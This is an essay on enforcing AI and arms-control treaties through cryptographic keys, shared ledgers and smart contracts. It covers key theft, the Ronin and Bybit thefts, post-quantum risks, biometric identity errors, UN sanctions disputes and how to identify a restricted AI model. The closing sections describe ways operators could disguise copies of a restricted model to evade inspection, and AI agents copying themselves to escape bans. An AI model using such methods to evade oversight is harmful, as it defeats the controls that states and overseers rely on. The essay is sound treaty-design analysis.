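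A cut in compute would also immediately reduce the number of copies of an AI system that could run at once, which better training methods could not quickly undo. Buterin has this effect in mind when he imagines people trying to stop a runaway superintelligence in a fast-moving conflict, where a tenfold or hundredfold reduction in compute might decide the outcome.

Buterin calls the pause a stopgap, because what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. If the compute needed for a task fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 7,800 over five years, even without faster hardware, and his scheme deliberately exempts laptops.

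## Stolen, lost and withheld keys

Licensed chips, deposit contracts and shared ledgers check signatures before they act. A valid signature shows that someone used the right private key, but not who that was or whether they signed willingly. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a news report that four Bitcoin wallets, idle since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins on 3 December 2026. The owners may have been reacting to a US government warning about older cryptography, since the coins went to newer, more secure types of address. But the ledger alone doesn't show whether an old wallet's owner has returned or a thief has the key, as Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation and his interviewers discuss in *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025).

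### Four ways a key can fail

A thief who copies a key leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing until the thief uses the copy. A holder who loses the only copy of a key can no longer sign, and nobody can recreate it. Someone may force a holder to sign, for example by threatening her family, or her own government may order her to. An iris lock on the key would not prevent either, because the person being scanned is the authorized holder. Finally, a holder may refuse to use her key.

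Theft and coercion usually produce approvals that should not have been given, while loss and refusal block legitimate ones. Protecting against one problem can make the other worse. For example, keeping a spare copy of a key in a second safe guards against loss but gives thieves a second place to steal it from.

If State A stops signing, it can claim that it lost its key. The other states can test this claim by offering to register a new key, which State A would use if it were telling the truth. They have no such test for coercion, because a forced signature looks the same as a willing one. Some security systems accept a code that appears to work normally but silently raises an alarm, but a government that helped design the treaty's system would know about the code.

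Lehmann explains that nobody can reset a private key on a blockchain the way a bank resets a password. If a thief had Nation A's key when Nation B attacked, the contract would pay Nation A's compensation into an account the thief controlled. The arbitrator's key matters even more in Lehmann's example, because only the arbitrator can report violations. If the arbitrator lost the key, nobody could trigger a penalty, and a thief who stole it could send the money to either nation. Requiring signatures from two of three keys prevents the loss or theft of a single key from blocking a penalty or misdirecting the money.

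### How many signatures to require

Suppose that each year, each of three holders has a 5% chance of having their key stolen and a 5% chance of losing it. These figures are invented, and for now we assume that each failure is independent of the others.

If all three keyholders must sign, a thief needs all three keys to forge an approval, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But a single lost key blocks all approvals, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If any two of the three can sign, a thief needs at least two keys, and approvals stop only if at least two are lost. The chance of each is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

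| Signatures required | Chance of a forged approval | Chance that lost keys stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Adding holders reduces both risks if the threshold stays just above half. Which risk matters more depends on what the signatures authorize. A forged approval could empty a treaty deposit, while a halt might only delay a payment until the holders replaced a key. If AI chips needed weekly permission from three bodies, as in Buterin's plan, a halt would shut down every machine.

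This arithmetic doesn't apply to refusal, because holders refuse when it benefits them rather than at random. If an accused state holds one of three keys and all three must sign before it pays a penalty, it has a veto and will almost certainly use it. Under a two-of-three rule, the other two holders can impose the penalty without its signature, whether or not the accusation is true.

The figures for theft are also too low if the keys share a weakness. Suppose all three holders use signing software from one company, and attackers have a 1% chance each year of corrupting it. The yearly chance of a forged approval under the three-of-three rule is then at least 1%, about 80 times the earlier figure. Allied holders cause a similar problem, as they did on the ten-state ledger. Two allies, for example, would control a two-of-three system.

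### The Ronin theft

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin ledger for its online game, Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which held their deposits and released them when five of nine key holders signed. If each key independently had a 5% chance of being stolen each year, a thief would get five of the nine about once in 30,000 years.

On 23 March 2022 an attacker withdrew 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a digital token worth about a dollar) from the Ronin Network bridge. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* put the total at roughly $625 million. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation that works for North Korea.

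Sky Mavis ran four of the nine key-holding computers, so the attacker got four signatures by breaking into one company. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the fifth came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign for it during a period of heavy use. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attacker used it three months later.

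Sky Mavis didn't notice the theft for six days because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It found out when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. It then raised the threshold from five of nine keys to eight. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the company had originally chosen five because some of the computers fell behind the rest of the network. Under the invented 5% risk, the change would raise the yearly chance of a halt from about 0.003% to 7.1%, because losing any two keys would now cause one.

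Ronin called the small number of key holders the root cause, and Sky Mavis planned to have more than 100 eventually. However, the concentration of keys seems to have mattered more than their number. If 51 of 100 keys were needed and one company held 51, breaking into that company would still be enough.

A treaty body could easily repeat the mistake. A small, short-staffed state might let an ally's technicians sign its routine entries for a month. The ledger would still count two votes, both controlled by one government. Such permissions should expire automatically.

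### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing its signers' keys. The FBI blames North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). Rivas, Santos and Sanz, in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025), count 401,347 ether among the losses and describe the theft as the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded.

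Bybit kept the money in an offline "cold" wallet, and at least three people had to approve any transfer. They did so through an interface from an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. An interim investigation traced the attack to a Safe developer's computer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The attackers altered the supplier's software so that it showed Bybit's signers a routine transfer, as Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains. When the signers approved it, they actually used their keys to sign an instruction that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

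Adding more signers would not have helped if they had all looked at the same false display. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends calculating the transaction's hash on a separate computer and having each signer compare it with the hash on the signing device. The check takes longer, and people who approve routine transfers every day may be tempted to skip it.

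For a treaty, each government could write its own transaction-checking program from a published specification. If State A's program showed a $20 million payment and State B's showed the same transaction as a change of ownership, both governments would know to stop. Relying on one supplier chosen by all the parties would give an attacker a single target, even if the supplier seemed neutral. The deposits would attract attackers, since the $20 billion in an earlier example is about 13 times what Bybit lost.

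Within days the thieves had converted some of the money into other currencies and spread it over thousands of addresses. The FBI could only publish the addresses it knew and ask private companies to block them. A treaty body that paid out a deposit by mistake on a public ledger would have no better way to get it back.

### Defences and what they cost

Secure hardware keeps a private key inside a device that can sign messages but is designed never to release the key. This makes the key harder to copy, but it doesn't stop the holder from signing something false. If the device breaks, the key is lost, so holders usually keep a backup, which needs equal protection. A state may also distrust a device that a rival made. Each state could use its own device, as long as all the devices produced signatures in the same format. A flaw in one device would then be less likely to affect the others.

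Nobody can reset a stolen or lost key, but a contract can keep a list of valid keys and let the other holders remove one and add another. Eight days after the Ronin theft, Sky Mavis had replaced all its old signing computers. But holders can also use this power to exclude a key's owner. If two of three holders can replace a key, they can expel the third just before a disputed vote. If all three must agree, nobody can replace a lost key, because its owner cannot sign.

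One compromise would let two holders propose a replacement key, which would take effect after 30 days unless someone uses the old key to object. A holder who had really lost the key could not object and would get a new one. But a thief with the old key could object, and so could a state that had falsely reported a loss.

A delay before payment gives people time to notice a forged approval. Ronin's new bridge was to require human review for very large withdrawals. Delay alone might not have exposed the original theft, which was discovered only because the money was gone and a user's withdrawal failed. During a seven-day wait, the money would still have been there and that withdrawal might have succeeded. Someone therefore has to review pending payments, and the treaty must specify who can cancel them. If any single key holder can cancel a payment, an accused state that holds a key regains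 its veto.

A week's delay does little harm when the signatures authorize payment of a fine, but it would be a serious problem if they were meant to stop a dangerous training run.

An emergency override lets somebody pause the software or reverse what it has done. Sky Mavis paused its bridge, and Ethereum's users rewrote their ledger to reverse the DAO theft. But the same power could cancel a deserved penalty, and states that turned to software because they could not agree on a trusted authority would still have to choose one to control the override.

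The parties can limit a panel's powers, for example by letting it freeze a deposit for 30 days but not move it, and by requiring the original holders to approve any correction. A dishonest panel could then cause a delay but could not take the money. Panel members could also lose their own keys, have them stolen or be forced to use them.

### Secrets on a permanent record

Replacing a key protects future messages but not encrypted files that other governments have already copied. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA) press release that Tsai quotes, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. A shared ledger of encrypted declarations would give them copies that they would otherwise have to collect themselves.

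Much of today's public-key cryptography relies on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. None exists yet, and *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* gives expert estimates from 2031 to 2038. Suppose State A uses elliptic curves to encrypt a declaration in 2027 and wants it to stay secret until 2047. Even if the computer arrived in 2038, rivals with a copy of the encrypted declaration could read it nine years early. State A could encrypt it again with a better method, but its rivals would still have the old copies.

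A commitment is much safer to leave on a permanent ledger because it contains no encrypted text. The best known quantum method for general search would cut the work of guessing a random 256-bit number from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to carry out. If State A has to send the declaration itself, it can encrypt the text with a shared secret key and deliver the key by diplomatic courier, which avoids RSA and elliptic curves.

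If someone finds a way to calculate private signing keys from public ones, every key that uses the broken method becomes unsafe at once. A three-of-three rule would then give no protection unless the holders used methods with different mathematical foundations.

The old entries would be easier to protect, because members can sign the ledger's latest hash with a new signature method before the old one fails. That hash depends on every earlier entry, so the new signatures protect the whole history from later forgery as long as the hash function remains secure, but no similar step can restore lost secrecy.

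Zero-knowledge proofs carry a less visible risk, which Drake illustrates with Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides its transactions with proofs built on elliptic curves. An attacker with a quantum computer could create any amount of the currency undetected. If a treaty used similar proofs, a state might falsely "prove" that its hidden warhead count was below the limit, and the system's secrecy would hide the fraud.

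### The cryptography findings of late 2026

In the last weeks of 2026, AI companies announced two separate sets of findings about cryptography. The first concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on hard lattice problems: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures.

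On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial. For lattices with a fixed number of components, each of size n, it grows roughly as n to a power proportional to log n, which is much slower than exponential growth. Without constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise n^(log₂ n) from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, and 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

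Those constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the new attack is much less efficient than the best earlier ones. The result also does not apply directly to how the two standards scale, because they keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. NIST (2026) assessed the results and announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

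The second set, most of which is secret, concerns cryptography already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government but did not publish the methods. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected algorithms or explained how badly the weaknesses damage them.

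Outside experts have tried to work out the answer from an NSA advisory issued on 2 December. It asks operators to list the algorithms their systems use and to look particularly for several types, including most elliptic curves smaller than P-384. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and P-384 might still serve as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm it leaves out is not necessarily insecure.

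Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to be wary of "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". That is sensible advice for a treaty, although his statement doesn't establish which algorithms are weak. A ledger meant to last for decades should not start with either as its only protection, since states already expect to have to replace both.

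The lattice standards are the obvious replacement, but the new attack on structured lattices is a reason not to rely on them alone. CIRG recommends using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes with different foundations. If a treaty ledger required both a lattice signature and an elliptic-curve signature on every entry, a forger would have to break both. It also recommends designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly.

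### Moving ledgers to new signatures

A 2026 executive order moved the US government's deadline for adopting quantum-resistant cryptography from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems to it in the first half of 2027.

Far more people have to agree to a change on a public blockchain. Bitcoin and Ethereum both identify owners with signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, the type Valsorda suspects. Drake aims to make Ethereum fully quantum-resistant by 2029. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) reports that the foundation is studying signatures built from hash functions and expects the research to continue beyond 2027. These signatures suit a ledger because it already depends on hashing.

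The main technical drawback is the size of the signatures. An elliptic-curve signature takes about 64 bytes, while one from the strongest version of ML-DSA takes 4,627. The difference matters on a public ledger with millions of transactions, but the ten-state ledger described earlier would have only about 40 routine entries a year. Each entry would carry one state's signature and seven approvals, so the larger signatures would add up to about 1.5 megabytes a year.

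Lost keys are harder to deal with, because an owner has to sign with the old key to move to a new one. Drake estimates that owners have permanently lost the keys to roughly a tenth of all bitcoins. Bitcoin's users can either freeze those coins or leave them for whoever first builds a suitable quantum computer. Freezing them would also take money from owners who were merely slow to move to new keys. A treaty with ten members could avoid this choice, because its secretariat would know who owned each key and could register a new one in person before the ledger stopped accepting the old signatures.

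If a manufacturer permanently built an elliptic-curve signature check into a million licensed AI chips and someone later broke that curve, the chips would accept forged permissions for as long as they worked. In its advisory, the NSA tells operators to plan separately for equipment they cannot update. A chip designer could instead build in a hash-based check from the start, or let the signers replace the check through an update. That update would also need a signature, and if it used the same broken curve, an attacker could install a replacement check before the signers did.

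## Disputes over who a person is and who may act for a state

People may disagree about whether a key's holder has the right to use it, even if nobody has stolen, lost or broken the key. Biometrics have a similar limit, because software can correctly match a fingerprint to a record that is wrong.

### Kenyans recorded as refugees

When Amina Saida applied for a Kenyan identity card in 2022, officials told her that her fingerprints were in the refugee database and that she must be from Somalia. Her parents are Kenyan citizens who had moved to the Dadaab refugee camp in 2006, when she was two. In April 2026 she was still waiting for her card, according to IPS's *Stateless at Home* (2026).

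Human Rights Watch (2025) estimates that about 40,000 Kenyan Somalis are in Kenya's refugee records, including children whose families needed food or shelter. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) registered them on the government's behalf, and its records included fingerprints after 2007. Every Kenyan must apply for an identity card at 18. The authorities compare each applicant's details and fingerprints with the refugee list, and refuse a card to anyone on it. People without a card cannot legally work or open a bank account. One man completed a college course but could not graduate because he had to show a card to rent the gown. The fingerprint matches were correct, so a more accurate scanner would not have helped any of these people.

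Three of those affected and a local rights group sued in 2021. In *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), a High Court of Kenya judge ruled that Kenyans do not lose their citizenship by registering as refugees. He gave the authorities 60 days to take everyone already cleared by vetting committees off the refugee records, and ordered them to restart vetting for the rest. He would not declare the unvetted people citizens, because each claim still needed checking. He also rejected the complaint that UNHCR had violated the petitioners' rights by sharing data with the government, because they had not proved a specific breach.

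Kenya's commissioner for refugee affairs told IPS that the government had cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and had 26,000 left. At that rate of about 2,000 a year, it would finish around 2039. Even clearance may not be enough to get a card. Adan Gure said officials vetted him in 2020 and promised him a card within three months, but he still had none.

A treaty agency that wrongly listed someone as a banned researcher could cause the same kind of harm. On a shared ledger the wrong entry would remain alongside any correction, so every border post and chip-rental company would have to check for corrections before acting on an entry.

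### Biometric records that change hands

Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh gave Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who might return. The refugees had fled atrocities by Myanmar's own forces. Myanmar reportedly agreed to take back about 42,000 of them (Human Rights Watch, 2021). From 2019, the data came from a registration that UNHCR and Bangladesh had carried out together, and refugees needed the resulting card to get aid.

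UNHCR said its staff had asked refugees whether it could share their data with Myanmar, and that those who refused could still get a card. But 23 of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed had thought the registration was only for aid and a headcount. One man later saw on his receipt, which was printed only in English, that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar. He said nobody had asked him. If that "yes" had been recorded on a ledger with a time and a signature, UNHCR would have had what looked like proof of his consent.

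UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch wanted refugees to be able to withdraw their consent, but withdrawal would not retrieve the copies in Myanmar. Twenty-one of those interviewed learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all went into hiding in other camps. As of June 2021, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to go back.

In Afghanistan, control of biometric data changed with the government. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, they reportedly captured some of the US military's handheld biometric scanners, which could each store several thousand profiles. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* includes the account of a former military commander whom the Taliban held for 12 days that November. They scanned his irises and fingerprints and told him they would kill him if the results confirmed that he had served.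 They found no match, despite his service, and let him go.

Accounts differ on how much data the Taliban obtained. One former official said the Taliban could use the army and police payroll system, which contained biometrics. A former government adviser said ministry staff had lost access to it a week before Kabul fell and believed that the United States had removed the servers. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan Data Breach and Resettlement Schemes* (2025), an anonymous volunteer who helps Afghans resettle testified that the main biometrics database went offline as Kabul fell and that the Taliban spent two years piecing together information from other records.

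Shutting down a central database does not erase the copies on portable devices. Members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, bought six used US military scanners through an online auction house. One contained the names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people, mostly Afghans and Iraqis. The data were unencrypted and could be opened with a well-documented standard password, according to *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022). The club warned the US Department of Defense, which referred it to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer did nothing. Two and a half months later, the club bought another scanner.

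A treaty agency could reduce this risk by storing each inspector's template only on her own card. The reader at the gate would compare a scan of her eye with the template on the card and store no data, so anyone who captured the reader would not get a list of inspectors. A watch list cannot work this way, because the people on it will not bring cards holding their own templates.

### Challenging a UN sanctions listing

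UN Security Council committees list people whose assets states must freeze and whom states must usually refuse entry. At first, people could do little to challenge their listing unless a government took up their case. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled EU measures against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Al-Qaida list, because nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a hearing. The next year the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson for that list, which now also covers Islamic State.

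The Ombudsperson normally spends four months gathering information and two more discussing the case with the listed person, then recommends keeping or removing the name. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. Kadi came off the list in 2012.

People on most other UN lists have weaker protection. They apply for removal through the Focal Point, and the committee responsible for the list decides. The Security Council gave the Focal Point a larger role in gathering information in 2024 but did not extend the 60-day rule to these lists. On the committee for Iran, a proposal passes only if no member objects within ten days (Sedehi 2026, *UN Sanctions on Iran*), so one objection can keep a wrongly listed person on the list.

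Suppose a program stopped listed researchers from renting AI chips as soon as their names appeared on a ledger. To match the Ombudsperson's protections, the operators would have to tell each researcher why she was listed and appoint an independent reviewer who could see the evidence. The 60-day rule would be easy to program, since the entry could expire unless the members signed to renew it. But no program can assess secret intelligence that a government refuses to show the reviewer. The drafters could make an entry lapse if the reviewer has not seen the evidence for it.

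The usual procedure would take about eight months, including the final 60 days, so the reviewer should be able to suspend the restriction in the meantime if the researcher's work posed little risk. The researcher would also need a way to complain without logging in, because a system that had mistaken her for someone else would lock her out of an appeals process that used the same identity check.

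### Two governments and one key

A treaty ledger would also need a rule for countries with two rival governments. The UN has faced this problem with Myanmar and Afghanistan. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and dismissed the country's UN ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, after he denounced the coup in the General Assembly. The army nominated a replacement, but Kyaw Moe Tun kept the seat. After taking Kabul, the Taliban asked to replace the ambassador of the government they had overthrown. He left in December 2021, and another diplomat from the old government's mission took charge.

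In December 2021 and in each of the next three years, the General Assembly postponed a decision on who should hold the seats of Myanmar and Afghanistan. Existing representatives stay in place until it decides, so each postponement favoured the governments that had lost power. In February 2022, however, the International Court of Justice let the military's representatives speak for Myanmar in a genocide case, while the ousted government's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, still held the country's seat in New York. In July 2025 Russia became the first country to recognise the Taliban government.

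If Myanmar had joined a treaty that used a ledger, and its signing key had gone to whoever held its UN seat, Kyaw Moe Tun could have signed declarations, but only the generals could have counted the weapons or let inspectors into a depot. The treaty could give whoever controls the sites a temporary key valid only for submitting reports and admitting inspectors. The state's vote and deposit would stay frozen until the members recognised one government. Some members might object that even a temporary key amounted to recognition, so the treaty should say that it does not.

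The key-replacement rule suggested earlier, which lets the holder of the old key object within 30 days, would not settle such a dispute. It would favour whichever side had the device holding the old key, and soldiers can seize that device from a foreign ministry. The members could vote on a new key instead, but on the ten-state ledger any four allies could block the change.

Rival governments may also claim the same assets. The Bank of England held about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold, worth roughly $1.9 billion in 2021. President Nicolás Maduro and the opposition leader Juan Guaidó had each appointed a board to run Venezuela's central bank, and both boards claimed the gold. Britain had recognised Guaidó as interim president in 2019, and the UK Supreme Court ruled in December 2021 that British courts had to accept that decision. Venezuela's highest court had annulled Guaidó's appointments,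 but in July 2022 an English judge refused to recognise those rulings.

Guaidó's board still did not get the gold, and at the end of 2022 opposition legislators voted to dissolve his interim government. The gold remained in London when US forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president.

The Bank could wait for the courts because it physically held the gold. A smart contract that checked only signatures would have paid whoever held the key of Venezuela's central bank in 2019, probably Maduro's officials. The drafters could let an arbitrator freeze a deposit when a second government claims it, but a freeze also does harm. Maduro's board said it wanted to spend the proceeds from the gold on fighting Covid-19 through a UN agency.

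The gold's location also mattered. If it had been in Moscow, Maduro's board could probably have withdrawn it. Even a deposit divided among four central banks could get stuck, because two of the banks might obey one Venezuelan government and two the other.

### How UN sanctions on Iran returned without a vote

In July 2015 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a nuclear deal that Iran had reached with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits and inspections, and the Security Council ended its earlier sanctions. The resolution also included a procedure, known as snapback, to restore the sanctions automatically.

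According to Sedehi, any participant in the deal that believed another was seriously failing to keep it could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but this vote was on continuing relief, so any one of them could bring the sanctions back with a veto, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

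The United States was the first to try to use snapback. It had left the deal in May 2018, but on 20 August 2020 it notified the Security Council that Iran was in breach. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 members replied that a country that had left the deal could not use its procedures. The Council's president said he could take no further action without agreement among the members. In September the United States declared the sanctions restored, but the UN did not act on the declaration and most governments ignored it. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

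Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a draft to continue the relief. Mishra (2025) reports that Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A later Russian and Chinese draft to allow more time also failed. According to the three European governments, six earlier resolutions came back into force on 28 September.

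Russia, China and Iran denied this. Their main procedural argument was that the Europeans had skipped the deal's own dispute process. According to Sedehi, the complaint should have gone to a joint commission and to foreign ministers for 15 days each, to an advisory board for 15 more, and back to the commission for five. The resolution's snapback paragraph mentions none of these steps, but the deal is annexed to the resolution. Sedehi notes that when Iran reduced its compliance after the American withdrawal, the Europeans had themselves argued that it had not completed the dispute process.

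The three countries also accused the Europeans of negotiating in bad faith and of breaking their promises to help Iran benefit from the deal. China, Iran and Russia's *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) called the attempt "legally and procedurally flawed". In their view, Resolution 2231 expired that day, ten years after the deal took effect, and the sanctions ended permanently.

The two sides have since acted on different interpretations of the law. The UN Secretariat updated the website of the Iran sanctions committee to show that the sanctions were back, and Russia asked it to remove the notice. At the Security Council's meeting on 10 July 2026, Russia objected that the Council could no longer discuss the subject, but the members voted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, to go ahead (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*, meeting transcript). On 9 September, the board of the International Atomic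 Energy Agency referred Iran to the Security Council. The next day, Russia and China opposed a push to reactivate the sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

A week later the United States proposed extending the mandate of the experts who were to monitor the sanctions. The mandate was due to end on 26 September, and extending it required a vote, although restoring the sanctions had not. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that the vote was again 11 to 2 with two abstentions. This time the motion failed, because permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones such as the agenda in July. Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) describes the vote as the end of the mandate.

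### What code would have settled

A program could have replaced some of the arguments about snapback with rules that the parties had agreed beforehand.

| Question | What a program could have done |
|---|---|
| Did 30 days pass without a resolution continuing the relief? | Answered it, though this was not the main dispute |
| Could the United States trigger snapback in 2020? | Answered it, if the drafters had decided whether leaving the deal cancelled a participant's key |
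| Did the Europeans have to complete the dispute process first? | Enforced either answer, if the drafters had chosen one |
| Had the Europeans acted in good faith? | Nothing, because this requires judgement |
| Would governments apply the sanctions? | Nothing, because customs officers and banks apply them |

In 2020 the answer would have depended on a detail of the code. If the program had listed authorised keys without a rule for removing them, it would have accepted the American signature, and the sanctions would have returned despite the objections of 13 Security Council members. If it had cancelled a country's key when that country left the deal, it would have rejected the American notice. Programmers would have had to choose between these rules in 2015, whereas negotiators can leave a point unclear when settling it might prevent a deal. According to a UN transcript, China's delegate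 told a later meeting that the Security Council had also never agreed on whether the three European states were entitled to use snapback.

The snapback resolution required only that one participant believed Iran had broken the deal, so in effect one signature could start the penalty without an oracle to establish the breach. This kept disputes about evidence from blocking the penalty, but it also let a single participant act on a weak case. Few states would accept that risk for a treaty deposit worth billions.

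Code also would not have changed what happened after 28 September. Sedehi expects many states to cite the legal dispute as a reason not to apply the sanctions, and the committee cannot act against them while Russia and China object. But a program that moved a deposit would have taken effect immediately despite their objections, and the dispute would then have been about whether to return the money.

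The penalty also did not restore inspections. By July 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency had lost continuity of knowledge at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities, according to the United Nations transcript of the Security Council meeting. American and Israeli attacks that began in February had made the agency's position much worse, so this loss is weak evidence of how well the sanctions worked. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June to begin talks on a new deal, and France said the sanctions could end only after a full agreement. Resolution 2231 made restoring the sanctions automatic, but lifting them again would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. An agreement that includes an automatic penalty should therefore also specify what ends it.

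### Which AI model is the restricted one

A treaty might also restrict a particular AI model, which the parties would then need to recognise. Inspectors could record the hash of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. This would identify only exact copies, because an operator could change the hash by adjusting one weight very slightly, with almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

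Inspectors could compare two models' weights directly and set a cut-off for similarity, much as biometric software does with faces. But an operator can reorder a model's internal units and adjust their connections to match, which changes the file but not the model's answers. The operator could also train a new model to imitate the restricted one's answers. The new model would have different weights but many of the same abilities. Comparing behaviour might detect such a copy, but it could also incriminate an honest developer whose model behaves similarly because it was trained on similar data.

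Such disputes would matter under the draft superintelligence treaty, which limits retraining an existing model to 10²³ operations, a tenth of its limit for training a new one. A developer that used 5 × 10²³ operations to retrain a model would break the treaty. But if it had first replaced half of the model's layers, it could argue that the result was a new model and that the higher limit applied. The drafters would have to specify how much of an old model a new one may contain.

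AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are even harder to tell apart. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability for AI agents, points out that they can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several copies running on different models. If a treaty agency banned an agent, its operator could delete it and immediately start an identical copy, and the agency would have to decide whether the ban covered the copy.

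The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which separates one AI agent from another by its lasting goals. It proposes a new type of company, the "A-corp", that humans would own and AI agents would run. Agents would need the company's property to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with agents with the same goals. Courts could then treat each company as one agent.

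Thin identification may be enough to assign blame under a treaty, because each state could be responsible for every AI system in its territory. But inspectors could not use either thin identification or an A-corp to work out which files a state must delete. A government secretly running a forbidden model would also have no reason to register it as a company.

A treaty could instead put the burden of proof on the developer. Anyone training a large model would have to keep signed records from the start of training, showing which earlier models and outputs they had used. If the records were missing, inspectors would treat the model as a copy of the restricted one. This would make it harder to disguise a copy, but a developer whose records were accidentally destroyed could lose a lawful model.
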